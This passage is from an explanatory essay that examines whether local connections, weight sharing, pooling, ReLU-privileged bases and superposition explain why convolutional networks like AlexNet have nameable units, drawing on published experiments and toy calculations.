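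These neurons are local, but they may not be easy to interpret. Neyshabur observed that they used sparsely scattered pixels within a neighbourhood instead of a solid patch, probably because adjacent pixels carry almost the same information. He didn't test whether people could describe what such a neuron responds to.

Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, trained fully connected networks on a much larger scale. They knew of no published result for a plain fully connected network trained on ImageNet, which helps to explain why claims about such networks had so little evidence. They used up to about 12 million photographs in some 11,000 categories, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and printed 25 sets of first-layer weights from each network.

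The result depended on data augmentation, in which Bachmann and colleagues randomly flipped and cropped the training images and blended pairs of them. With augmentation, the weights became more structured and more localised as the number of images grew, but without it they remained largely structureless even after training on the whole collection.

This partly reconciles the two claims. Fully connected networks can develop localised first-layer weights from photographs without a penalty on dense weights, so the view that Ingrosso and Goldt report is too broad, unless augmentation counts as special regularisation. The statement by Olah and colleagues is also too broad, because it implies that every network trained on a visual task develops localised weights. Neyshabur's ordinary network kept its dense weights even though he also used augmentation, but he trained it on far smaller image collections.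 Localised weights seem to require large amounts of varied data, at least without a method that deletes weights.

The evidence for Gabor filters in particular is weaker. Bachmann and colleagues describe their weights as localised, not as striped or oriented, and their pictures show only the largest of the three colour weights at each pixel, which hides contrasts between colours. They also judged the weights by eye and reported no score such as the IPR.

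Augmentation may help because random crops shift a picture's content, so the same edge appears in many places. This makes photographs more like the artificial images, in which every pattern is equally likely at every position. The explanation is untested, since Bachmann and colleagues only compared weights trained with all the augmentations to weights trained with none.

Using augmentation during pre-training also raised one network design's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.9% to 91.5%. Someone comparing a convolutional network with a poorly trained fully connected one could therefore attribute a difference to wiring when training caused it.

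### Local wiring without shared weights

Convolution combines local connections with weight sharing, so either could cause a difference between a convolutional and a fully connected network. Locally connected networks don't share weights, so they help to separate the two effects.

Neyshabur compared all three designs in shallow and deep networks. His shallow networks had one layer of the design being tested, with 9 by 9 pixel patches in the local versions, followed by two fully connected layers. His deep networks had eight such layers with 3 by 3 patches. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 passes through the training images.

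| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 87.1% | 89.8% |
| Local, without sharing | 85.9% | 86.1% |
| Fully connected | 78.6% | 63.6% |

Removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in the shallow network and 3.7 in the deep one. Removing local connections as well lowered it by a further 7.2 and 22.5 points, respectively. With β-LASSO, the shallow fully connected network reached 85.2%, nearly as high as the locally connected one.

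A theoretical result points the same way. Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchically Compositional Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, summarise theorems about functions that combine a few inputs at a time, such as

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_8) = h\Big(g_1\big(f_1(x_1,x_2),\,f_2(x_3,x_4)\big),\; g_2\big(f_3(x_5,x_6),\,f_4(x_7,x_8)\big)\Big)$$

Some functions are built from simpler functions that each take only a few inputs, much as larger parts are made up of smaller ones. A deep network whose local connections match this structure can approximate such a function with a number of weights that grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while for a shallow network the number can grow exponentially. This advantage comes from locality at each level, and weight sharing adds a smaller one.

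Both results concern accuracy or efficiency, though, and neither implies that the intermediate values $f_1$ or $g_1$ correspond to anything a person could name. Deza and colleagues also trained networks on images whose pixels they had scrambled in a fixed way. Convolutional networks became less accurate at recognising objects, but fully connected ones did not. Convolutional networks trained on scrambled images would make a good test of the locality hypothesis, because their wiring is still local while the patches no longer contain coherent pieces of the scene, but Deza and colleagues measured only how well the networks performed.

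Two older studies are more informative about the units themselves. In *Emergence of Complex-Like Cells in a Temporal Product Network*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) trained a layer whose neurons each saw 20 by 20 pixels. Neighbouring neurons had separate weights. In one version, the pattern of weights repeated every 20 pixels, and in another it didn't repeat at all. The layer learned by sparse coding, so it had to reconstruct each image from as few active neurons as possible.

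First-layer units can be interpretable without shared weights. The neurons in Gregor and LeCun's locally connected networks became detectors for edges at particular angles, even in the version without shared weights. In that version, training also encouraged groups of neighbouring neurons to be active together, and neurons with similar preferred angles ended up next to each other, much as they do in the visual cortex of monkeys.

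It is less clear that edge detectors require local wiring. Gregor and LeCun remark that restricting each neuron to a small patch does little harm, because sparse coding produces highly localised filters and sets most weights to zero anyway. Sparse coding on separate image patches, where each neuron could use the whole patch, gave similar edge detectors. The main difference was that the locally connected neurons mostly centred their edges within their patches, since a neighbour could represent an edge further along. Requiring few neurons to be active may therefore explain these edge detectors more than the local wiring does.

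### Faces and cats in a network without sharing

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether a locally connected network could form units for whole objects. Their network had a billion weights and learned from 10 million unlabeled frames of YouTube videos. Each of its three stages consisted of a layer with local connections and unshared weights, then pooling, then a step that evened out local contrast. In the first stage, each neuron took input from an area of 18 by 18 pixels. The training objective favored reconstructing the input with few active pooled units.

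To look for a face detector, Le and colleagues ran 37,000 images through the trained network, 13,026 of which showed faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest response and kept the one that best separated faces from other images. Always answering "no face" would be right for 64.8% of the images. They built similar tests for human bodies and cat faces, with the same proportion of images showing the target.

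| | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best first-layer neuron after training | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Autoencoder with 3 layers | 72.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Autoencoder with 6 layers | 70.9% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

Choosing the best neuron with the same images that produce its score inflates that score, but the untrained network had the same advantage and did little better than always answering "no". An image that Le and colleagues optimised to activate the best face neuron also looked like a face. The scores are still modest for something called a detector, since the best neuron, at 81.7% accuracy, was wrong on about 6,800 of the 37,000 images.

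The network had no shared weights, so units that respond to faces or cats don't depend on weight sharing. But the table is also evidence against locality as a full explanation. The two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, also had local connections but scored about 6 to 11 points lower. The untrained network scored lower too, although it had the same wiring as the trained one. Le and colleagues found that the contrast step added about 3 points to the score on faces, and that changing the size of the receptive fields made only a slight difference. When they retrained the network without the frames in which a program had found a face, the best neuron's score on faces fell to 72.5%.

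### Units that see most of the image

Le and colleagues resized the test images to fit the top neurons' receptive fields, so the best face neuron received input from the whole face. We can name what a neuron like this responds to, but not because its receptive field is too small for it to respond to anything else.

Small receptive fields are probably not the main reason for the nameable units in AlexNet's deeper layers. A conv5 neuron has a receptive field 163 pixels wide, which covers about half of the image. In the AlexNet that Bau and colleagues studied, conv5 still had the highest share of nameable units, even if that is partly because objects are easier to name than textures. In the naming test by Gale and colleagues, fc6 units, whose receptive fields cover the whole image, did about as well as conv5 units.

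Deep units respond to a much smaller area than their wiring allows, as Zhou and colleagues found in pool5. A defender of the hypothesis could cite this in reply, but the wiring alone can't explain the smaller area. The learned weights must account for much of it, as they do when a fully connected neuron becomes localised.

AlexNet's convolutional layers are local only in space, which is a further difficulty for the idea that later layers build nameable wholes from nameable parts. A conv5 neuron takes input from a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, but at each of the nine positions it receives all 192 channels on its graphics card, with a separate weight for each. It could add a channel for dog faces to a channel for dots as easily as it could combine eyes with a nose. Girshick and colleagues found a pool5 unit that responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots, and it had the same local wiring as the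 more nameable pool5 units.

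## Shared weights and pooling

A conv5 filter that responds to dog faces does so at all 169 positions of its 13 by 13 grid, because every position uses the same weights. This could make units easier to name because the network doesn't have to learn the same pattern again for each position, each filter learns from more examples, and researchers can count 169 neurons as one unit. Several studies have compared networks with and without weight sharing, but mostly for accuracy. None seems to have compared how many of their units people can name.

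### A hundred patterns at 169 positions

Suppose a layer has to detect 100 patterns at every position of a 13 by 13 grid. A convolutional layer can do this with 100 filters, but a fully connected layer needs a separate neuron for each pattern at each position, or 16,900 in total. AlexNet's fc6 has only 4,096 neurons, enough to detect 24 patterns at every position.

A fully connected layer of that size can't have a separate neuron for every pattern at every position. It could represent positions more coarsely, since 100 patterns on a 6 by 6 grid take only 3,600 neurons. It could ignore position, so that one neuron responds to a dog's face anywhere in the picture. Or it could mix patterns, so that one neuron responds to a dog's face on the left and to a wheel on the right. Of these three options, only mixing would make the neurons harder to interpret.

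A single layer can't always detect a feature regardless of its position, as the earlier edge filter with weights 1, 0 and −1 shows. In a row of five pixels, the filter fits at three positions. A single neuron meant to detect the edge at any of them would have the sum of the three sets of weights, which is 1, 1, 0, −1, −1. On a row with a bright line in the middle (2, 2, 9, 2, 2), the convolutional layer outputs 0, 0, 7, detecting the edge on the line's right side. The single neuron outputs 0 because it adds the −7 from the line's left side to the 7 from its right side before applying the ReLU.

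A network with no convolution therefore needs position-specific neurons in its first layer, and only later layers can combine them. But fc6 already receives conv5's responses, which are never negative and so can't cancel in this way. An fc6 neuron can respond to a pattern anywhere by giving the same positive weight to all 36 pooled positions of one channel. The shortage of neurons is thus a stronger argument about fully connected networks than about AlexNet's own fully connected layers. (A convolutional layer can run short of units too, as conv5 has only 256 channels, but it doesn't spend any of them on copies for other positions.)

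Fully connected networks do learn such copies, as Ingrosso and Goldt found when they trained one on artificial images. But its neurons learned only two kinds of pattern, so it had more neurons than it needed. The experiment therefore can't show whether a shortage of neurons leads to mixing, and that remains untested.

### More examples for each filter

Weight sharing also changes how a filter learns. Let $E$ be the network's error on one photograph, $x$ the input to conv5, and $\delta_k(p,q)$ the rate at which $E$ changes with the weighted sum of channel $k$ at position $(p,q)$. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight, is then

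$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_k(u,v,c)} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q} \delta_k(p,q)\; x(p+u,\,q+v,\,c)$$

Without sharing, each of the 169 neurons would have its own weights and receive only its own term of this sum. Sharing makes the filter less likely to fit something peculiar to one part of the picture, because a weight change that helps at one position but does harm at the others tends to cancel out. Pooling after conv5 limits this gain, since it keeps only one response from each of 36 neighbourhoods, and so at most 36 of the 169 terms are nonzero for each photograph.

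A locally connected layer could in theory learn the same weights at every position. *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity* (2020) reports that in practice it overfits the training images instead. Pogodin, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, tested two remedies. The first showed the network several shifted copies of each image at once. The second let the weights at different positions diverge during training and averaged them from time to time.

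| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.3% | 63.5% |
| Locally connected | 80.9% | 46.7% |
| with 16 shifted copies of each image | 85.0% | not tested |
| with averaging after every batch of images | 87.4% | 61.7% |
| with averaging after every 10 batches | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| with averaging after every 100 batches | 82.0% | 54.5% |

Averaging the weights after every batch has much the same effect as pooling the gradients from different positions, and it recovers most of the lost accuracy. The averaging was only partial, since the filters were 3 by 3 and only neurons three steps apart shared their weights, so each channel still had nine versions of its filter. The ImageNet figures come from a single run of each network.

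Weight sharing doesn't completely prevent overfitting. Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in the Machine*, trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether the first three layers shared weights. On CIFAR-10, both networks classified every training image correctly, but the network with sharing classified only 67.1% of new images correctly, and the one without, 64.7%. Randomly shifting the training images raised the best results to 77.4% with sharing and 73.2% without. They conclude that networks without sharing can match convolutional ones if trained on enough shifted images, but on CIFAR-10 this holds only against a convolutional network trained without shifts.

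They also measured how much the filters at different positions differed in networks trained on handwritten digits. The filters drifted apart during training on ordinary digits but became more alike when the digits were shifted, and larger shifts strengthened this effect. Rotating the digits did not have this effect, and adding noise had it only at the highest noise levels. Varying the position of the digits in the training images can therefore partly replace weight sharing, though the filters never became identical.

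Sharing weights makes no difference on some tasks. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) proves that convolutional networks can efficiently learn certain functions of a few neighbouring inputs, and the same proof works for locally connected networks, which do not share weights. The training argument is therefore well supported on photographs, but only as an explanation of accuracy.

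### The units of networks with and without sharing

These pairs of networks would be ideal for testing whether sharing makes units easier to name. Pogodin and colleagues compared them with recordings from monkeys' brains. The locally connected ImageNet network matched the first visual area, V1, slightly better than the convolutional one did, with scores of 0.542 and 0.493. The early layers apparently didn't need sharing to resemble V1, which is known for neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. But the score is based on whole layers, so it provides little evidence about single units.

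The closest comparison of units comes from Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*. They trained convolutional and locally connected networks with the same number of neurons on photographs from 565 categories. They also trained a third kind, locally connected networks with a training penalty for differences between the weights of neighbouring neurons, which acts as a soft form of weight sharing.

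Lu and colleagues showed each network striped patterns and recorded which angle activated each first-layer neuron most. The preferred angles were equally varied in the convolutional and locally connected networks. For the last layer, they compared responses to 500 pictures each of faces, tools and places. Both networks had neurons that preferred one of the three categories, but these neurons were scattered without any order. Only the network with the penalty had connected regions for each category.

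Neurons that prefer faces or tools thus developed both with and without weight sharing. But Lu and colleagues wanted to know where these neurons lie, not how selective they are or whether people can name what they respond to. A convolutional network could still have many more nameable units than a network without weight sharing.

### Counting 169 neurons as one unit

In the AlexNet that Bau and colleagues studied, people could name 194 of conv5's 256 units, or 76%. If each neuron were counted separately, the total would be 32,786 of 43,264, also 76%. Counting a channel as one unit therefore does not raise the share of nameable units when all the neurons in the channel are identical.

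Counting neurons and counting patterns can give different results when neurons at different positions differ, as they can in a locally connected layer. Suppose such a layer has good detectors for 100 patterns in the central 5 by 5 positions, where most photographs show their subject, and unclear ones elsewhere. Only 25 of every 169 neurons, or 15%, are nameable, but grouping the neurons by pattern would give 100%, because every pattern has a nameable detector somewhere. In a convolutional layer the two counts agree, because weight sharing extends a good detector to positions where the network could never have learned it.

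This imbalance between centre and edges is realistic. In the networks with the penalty, Lu and colleagues found varied preferred angles near the centre of the image and more uniform ones towards the edges. Switching off half of the neurons in the varied regions reduced accuracy to 58% of its normal level, while switching off half in the uniform regions reduced it to 91%.

Weight sharing also makes a network less work to study. Olah and colleagues consider this one of their biggest advantages over neuroscientists, who face tens of thousands of copies of each feature in the brain. They call it key to making it plausible to understand a whole vision network. Convolutional networks may therefore have their reputation for interpretability partly because a few hundred units per layer are practical to inspect.

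To remove the effect of counting, researchers could score conv5 one neuron at a time. For example, they could take the neuron at the centre of each channel's grid, find the photographs that activate it most, and ask people to name what the photographs have in common. They would then be choosing from the same number of photographs for a conv5 neuron as for an fc6 neuron. No published study seems to have done this.

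### What equivariance guarantees and what pooling changes

Let $T_t$ be the operation that shifts an image or a map of responses by $t$, so that $(T_t x)(p) = x(p-t)$. A layer $f$ is translation equivariant if

$$f(T_t x) = T_t f(x)$$

for every shift $t$, which means that shifting the image first or the responses afterwards gives the same result. Weiler points out that this requires the same bias and the same nonlinearity at every position, as well as the same weights. With small filters, it also works for parts of a picture. If a dog moves in front of a still background, the responses to the dog move with it, and the responses to distant parts of the background stay where they are.

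Equivariance guarantees that a label that fits a channel at one position also fits it at the others, except near the image borders. A channel may still have no label that fits, since random filters are equivariant too.

Pooling adds some tolerance to small shifts. Take a row of seven responses and pool it as AlexNet does, keeping the largest of every three and moving two steps at a time:

| Responses | After pooling |
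|---|---|
| 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 5 |

The middle value is 5 in all three cases, so the shift doesn't affect a neuron in the next layer that depends on it. This could help later units respond to a whole face even when the distance between the eyes and the nose varies. The idea is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested whether networks with pooling have more nameable units.

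The table also shows that pooling loses information. A shift by two steps moves the pooled values one place to the right, as equivariance requires, but a shift by one step changes the values. If there had been a weaker response next to the 5, it could have disappeared. Pooling over the whole channel would remove all information about position and make the result fully invariant, meaning that shifts no longer affect it. AlexNet instead keeps 36 pooled positions, and fc6 has separate weights for each.

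Steps of more than one pixel can also break equivariance through aliasing. For example, conv1 filters move in steps of four pixels, so if an image has stripes that repeat every four pixels, a filter lines up with them the same way at every position in a row. If it responds at one position, it responds at all of them. Shifting the image by two pixels swaps light and dark, and the whole row of responses drops to zero instead of moving.

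Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how much each layer of several convolutional networks contributes to such failures. Much of the error came from shrinking the grid, and much from nonlinearities. A nonlinearity such as the ReLU puts sharp corners into a smooth pattern of responses, and the grid can be too coarse to represent them.

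### Stripes from random filters

One combination of convolution and pooling produces units with a simple preferred pattern before any training. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, studied a unit that applies one filter $f$ across a region $x$ of $n$ by $n$ pixels, squares the responses and adds them up:

$$p(x) = \sum_{i,j} \big[(f * x)_{ij}\big]^2$$

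They proved that, among all inputs with the same overall contrast, the one that activates this unit most is a regular wave:

$$x[m,s] = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{n}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi m v}{n} + \frac{2\pi s h}{n} + \varphi\right)$$

The numbers $v$ and $h$ set the angle and spacing of the stripes, and $\varphi$ sets their position. The proof describes both the filter and the input as mixtures of waves. Convolution multiplies the strength of each wave in the input by its strength in the filter, so the sum of squares is highest when the input consists only of the wave that is strongest in the filter. This is true even for a random filter, in which one wave will nearly always be slightly stronger than the rest. Changing $\varphi$ doesn't affect the sum, so the unit responds equally wherever the stripes are.

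The exact result holds only if the filter wraps around the edges of the region and its strongest component isn't uniform brightness. Without wrapping, a wave is still close to the best input when the region is much larger than the filter.

The proof depends on weight sharing. Saxe and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving some networks a different random filter at each position. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points on greyscale photographs of toys and by 1.5 points on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. They did not ask people to judge the units, but the theorem implies that activation maximisation should produce clean stripes for an untrained pooling unit with shared weights. Most people could easily describe those stripes, so a picture that is easy to describe does not prove that a unit has learned anything.

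AlexNet's pooling, however, keeps the largest response instead of adding up squared responses. With a fixed amount of contrast, the best input for such a unit puts all the contrast into one patch proportional to the filter, so if the filter is random, the best input is too. The patch can lie anywhere in the pooled area, so the unit still tolerates shifts but doesn't prefer stripes. The theorem therefore can't explain the striped filters in AlexNet's conv1, which must come from training.

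### Rotated, scaled and recoloured copies

A convolutional layer saves a network from learning shifted copies of a feature, but not rotated, resized, recoloured or mirrored ones. Olah and colleagues found many such copies in Inception V1. Ten of its units detect curves, each at a different angle. To check that such units are copies, the researchers rotated images that activated one unit and saw the others respond in turn. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers. Other units detect the same arrangement of colours in different hues. Mirror-image pairs are common in the middle layers, such as units for dog snouts pointing left and right.

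The weights show the same regularity. Each curve detector receives positive weights from earlier detectors for curves at the same angle and negative weights from those for the opposite angle. This pattern rotates from one detector to the next. Researchers who understand one detector in the family therefore largely understand the rest, although Olah and colleagues warn that some copies are inexact or missing.

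If sharing weights across positions makes units easier to interpret, sharing them across angles should help further. Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on Inception V1 in which half of the units had 16 rotated copies built in and the other half had to respond equally to all rotations. In one early layer, they found families of units for curves, object boundaries, sharp bends and parted fur, all of which also occur in the ordinary network.

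This supports the view that the families in the ordinary network are real, and Olah and colleagues count it as a successful prediction. It is weak evidence that more sharing makes units easier to name, because the design guarantees that the copies match exactly, whether or not training produced cleaner units. The study does not report how many units were nameable in either network, and the researchers identified the families by eye. The new network also had very poor accuracy, which the researchers attribute to a lack of tuning.

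### Learning equivariance without convolution

Networks of other designs can become partly equivariant through training. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, compared four convolutional networks with two later designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. Both cut the image into patches and then combine information from all of them. For each channel $c$ and each shift or rotation $T$, they calculated

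$$\max_{c'}\ \mathrm{corr}\big(f_c(Tx),\; T f_{c'}(x)\big)$$

This compares the channel's responses to the transformed image with the transformed responses to the original image. The maximum over $c'$ allows a different channel to provide the match, as when one curve detector responds in place of another after the transformation.

For shifts of 1 to 32 pixels, the convolutional networks were more equivariant in their early and middle layers. For rotations, the best match in the early layers was often a different channel, which confirms on a larger scale that networks learn rotated copies. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with fewer channels were more equivariant to shifts. Bruintjes and colleagues suggest that a network with limited capacity has to use more efficient representations.

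Gruver and colleagues came to a different conclusion from 410 trained networks. They measured how fast a network's output changes when the image begins to shift:

$$\mathrm{LEE}(f) = \frac{1}{d}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left\| \frac{d}{dt}\, T_{-t} f(T_t x)\Big|_{t=0} \right\|^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of outputs, $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over images, and $T_{-t}$ shifts the output back if the output has positions. More accurate networks had lower errors. Among networks of similar accuracy, convolutional ones had no significant advantage over Vision Transformers and Mixers. More training data and better training methods reduced the error at least as much as changes to the architecture did.

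The two results are compatible, because Gruver and colleagues compared the final outputs, while Bruintjes and colleagues found the difference in the early and middle layers. Researchers look for nameable units in the intermediate layers, so the second comparison is more relevant here. But neither study included a network without weight sharing. As Pogodin and colleagues note, Vision Transformers and Mixers also apply the same weights to every patch.

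Ott and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a version that did not share weights. After training on ordinary digits, the convolutional network classified only 36.7% correctly when the digits were shifted by up to a quarter of the image, and the version without sharing classified 37.2%. Neither used pooling, and both ended in fully connected layers trained only on centred digits. After training on shifted digits, they reached 99.1% and 98.5%, respectively.

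## Why concepts line up with single channels

Local connections and shared weights don't restrict how a layer mixes channels. A dog's face could appear as a large value in one conv5 channel, or as slightly higher values in some channels and slightly lower values in others. Later layers could use either form. Local connections and shared weights therefore can't explain why so many concepts line up with single channels.

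At each position, conv5 produces 256 responses, one per channel. Together they form a vector $\mathbf{h}$ in a space with one axis for each channel. A weighted combination of channels corresponds to another direction $\mathbf{v}$, and its response is $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}$. If single channels are special, the axes should be easier to interpret than other directions.

### Random blends and a rotated conv5

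Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, concluded that single units are no more meaningful than random directions in activation space. They compared the images that most strongly activated a single unit with the images that had the largest response along a random direction. The images in each set seemed to share a theme, both in AlexNet and in a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits. On this view, the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units. But they judged the images by eye and did not calculate a score.

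Zhou and colleagues tested the claim by replacing the axes of conv5 with random ones and using Network Dissection to count the concepts detected. The count should fall if training places concepts on the axes, but stay about the same if the original axes represent concepts no better than any other directions.

To replace the axes, they multiplied $\mathbf{h}$ by a random rotation $Q$, which turns all 256 axes at once and keeps them at right angles. Each new channel is a blend of the old ones. With only two channels, one for dogs' faces and one for lamps, a rotation might look like this:

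$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Image region | Original channels | Rotated channels |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 5, 0 | 3, −4 |
| Lamp | 0, 5 | 4, 3 |

The first rotated channel responds to both objects, so neither object's name describes it accurately. But the rotation loses no information. The original dog response can be recovered from the rotated channels as 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × (−4) = 5.

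In an AlexNet trained on scenes, the rotated conv5 had 80% fewer unique concept detectors than the original. Zhou and colleagues also tried smaller rotations and found that larger rotations left fewer detectors. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on 365 kinds of scene and one on ImageNet. Both lost many detectors, and the scene network lost more because it had more to begin with.

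One test of whether a network can still use the rotated responses kept the layers up to pool5 fixed and retrained fc6 to fc8 from scratch. Accuracy on the 365 scene categories rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without the rotation and to 51.7% with it. This similarity is expected, because fc6 can undo any rotation by adjusting its weights. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even though one has far fewer nameable units.

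One of their examples helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. The top images for one random blend consistently showed heads, but across the whole collection the blend overlapped less with labelled heads than a single unit did. A blend's top images can be coherent if its few most extreme responses all come from one of its channels.

The experiment shows that single channels line up with concepts much better than random directions, each of which mixes all 256 channels. It does not show whether a well-chosen mix of a few channels would do better still.

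### ReLU treats the axes differently

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes a privileged basis if something about the network makes those axes special. In AlexNet, the ReLU does this by acting on each channel separately. For a list of weighted sums $\mathbf{z}$, in general

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Q\mathbf{z}) \neq Q\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{z})$$

If the rotation in the two-channel example comes before the ReLU instead of after it, the dog's face gives 3 and −4, which the ReLU turns into 3 and 0. Rotating back produces 1.8 and 2.4, which looks like a weak response to a dog and a slightly stronger one to a lamp. A rotation before the ReLU therefore changes what the network computes, whereas the next layer can undo a rotation after it.

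Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small networks whose inputs are artificial features. A feature is a property of the input that the network might represent, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Their first network compresses the features into a smaller hidden layer with weights $W$, then reconstructs them with $W^{\top}$. The hidden layer has no ReLU. For any rotation $O$, $(OW)^{\top}(OW) = W^{\top}W$, so rotating the hidden layer leaves the output unchanged, and nothing favors lining the features up with single neurons. When they added a ReLU to the hidden layer, many neurons came to represent one feature each.

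A related experiment shows why alignment can be useful. A network with six hidden neurons had to calculate the absolute value of each of three features. Two ReLU neurons are enough for each feature, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. After training, each feature had its own pair of neurons, one for positive values and one for negative. A neuron that added two features before the ReLU would have mixed them in a way the output layer could not easily undo.

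These small networks are fully connected, since every hidden neuron receives every feature. Features can therefore line up with single neurons without convolution. AlexNet's fc6 and fc7 also use ReLUs, as do most fully connected networks. A privileged basis helps explain why either kind of network can have nameable units, but it can't by itself explain why one kind would have more.

A privileged basis does not guarantee that concepts line up with single channels. Elhage and colleagues describe it as the minimum needed to ask whether a neuron is interpretable. Zhou and colleagues rotated only conv5. Rotating fc6 as well would show whether its axes are as special as those of conv5.

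### More features than channels

Even with a privileged basis, some units are polysemantic, like Girshick and colleagues' unit for dog faces and arrays of dots. One possible reason is that the feature directions don't line up with the axes, as in the rotated conv5, in which case a suitable rotation would separate the features again. The other possible reason is superposition, where the layer represents more features than it has units. The feature directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

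A feature in superposition is useful only if later layers can recover its value despite interference from the others, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field. Elhage and colleagues studied when this trade-off is worthwhile. In their basic set-up, each feature $x_i$ is absent (zero) with probability $S$, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network squeezes $n$ features into $m$ numbers and then reconstructs them:

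$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The smallest case has a single number $h$ and two features, say a dog's face and an array of dots. The features are equally important, and each is present with probability $p = 1 - S$, independently of the other.

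The network could use $h$ for the dog alone, with $W = (1, 0)$. It then reconstructs the dog perfectly and guesses the same value for the dots every time. The best guess is the dots' average strength, $p/2$, which gives an average loss of $p/3 - p^2/4$.

Or the network could store both features in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$, so that $h$ is the dog's strength minus the dots' strength. With no bias, it reconstructs the dog as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the dots as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. The reconstruction is exact when at most one is present. If both are present, with strength 0.8 for the dog and 0.6 for the dots, then $h$ is 0.2. The reconstructions are 0.2 and 0, so each is off by 0.6. The average loss is $p^2/3$.

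| Chance that each feature is present | Loss if the network ignores the dots | Loss if both features share $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Sharing is better when $p$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. Rarer features collide less often, so the network benefits more from representing both. Elhage and colleagues found a similarly abrupt switch when they trained networks of this size. Without the final ReLU, which removes the negative interference, a network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

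In this example $h$ can be negative, unlike the units in conv5. The version with a ReLU in the hidden layer is closer to them. Elhage and colleagues trained that version with ten features and five neurons, running 1,000 training attempts at each level of rarity and keeping the best. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and at intermediate levels of rarity both kinds of neuron appeared in the same network.

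In a larger network that calculated absolute values, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and other features with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest responses nearly all come from the main feature, while its weaker responses come from a mixture. This resembles the conv5 channel described by Yosinski and colleagues, which responds to dog faces and, more weakly, to flowers. The resemblance doesn't prove that superposition is the cause in AlexNet, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

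### Fewer features at each position, but rarer ones

Superposition suggests one way convolution might increase mixing and another way it might reduce it. Both are inferences from the toy model, which contains no images or convolution.

Convolution should reduce the mixing of features within a channel, because a layer that doesn't need separate copies of each pattern for different places has fewer features to represent.

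The toy model offers only limited support for this. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the rarity of the features mattered, but their number hardly did as long as it was much larger than the number of dimensions. If photographs contain far more useful features than conv5 has channels, cutting the number of features might not reduce mixing at all.

The other inference is that locality should increase mixing, because it makes each feature rarer. Suppose one photograph in ten contains a dog's face, which is equally likely to be at any of conv5's 169 positions. An fc6 unit that detects the face anywhere finds it in 10% of photographs, but any one conv5 position contains it in only 0.06%. The true figure is somewhat higher, because a face activates several neighbouring positions. In the two-feature example, sharing reduces the loss to about 1/9 when features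 are present 10% of the time, and to about 1/1,700 at 0.06%. Summing the errors over all 169 positions multiplies both losses equally, so it doesn't change the comparison.

Locality also affects which features occur together. In the toy model, features tend to share a direction if they never occur together and to stay separate if they often do. A dog's face and a lamp may appear in the same photograph but rarely at the same position, so locality too would encourage more mixing in conv5 than in fc6.

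The prediction is different for a network with no convolution. A first-layer neuron in such a network may respond to an edge in one place, and that feature is as rare as it is for a convolutional neuron at the same position. If so, the fully connected network has many more features that are equally rare, and one would expect at least as much mixing as in a convolutional layer. However, the toy model suggests that the extra features might make little difference.

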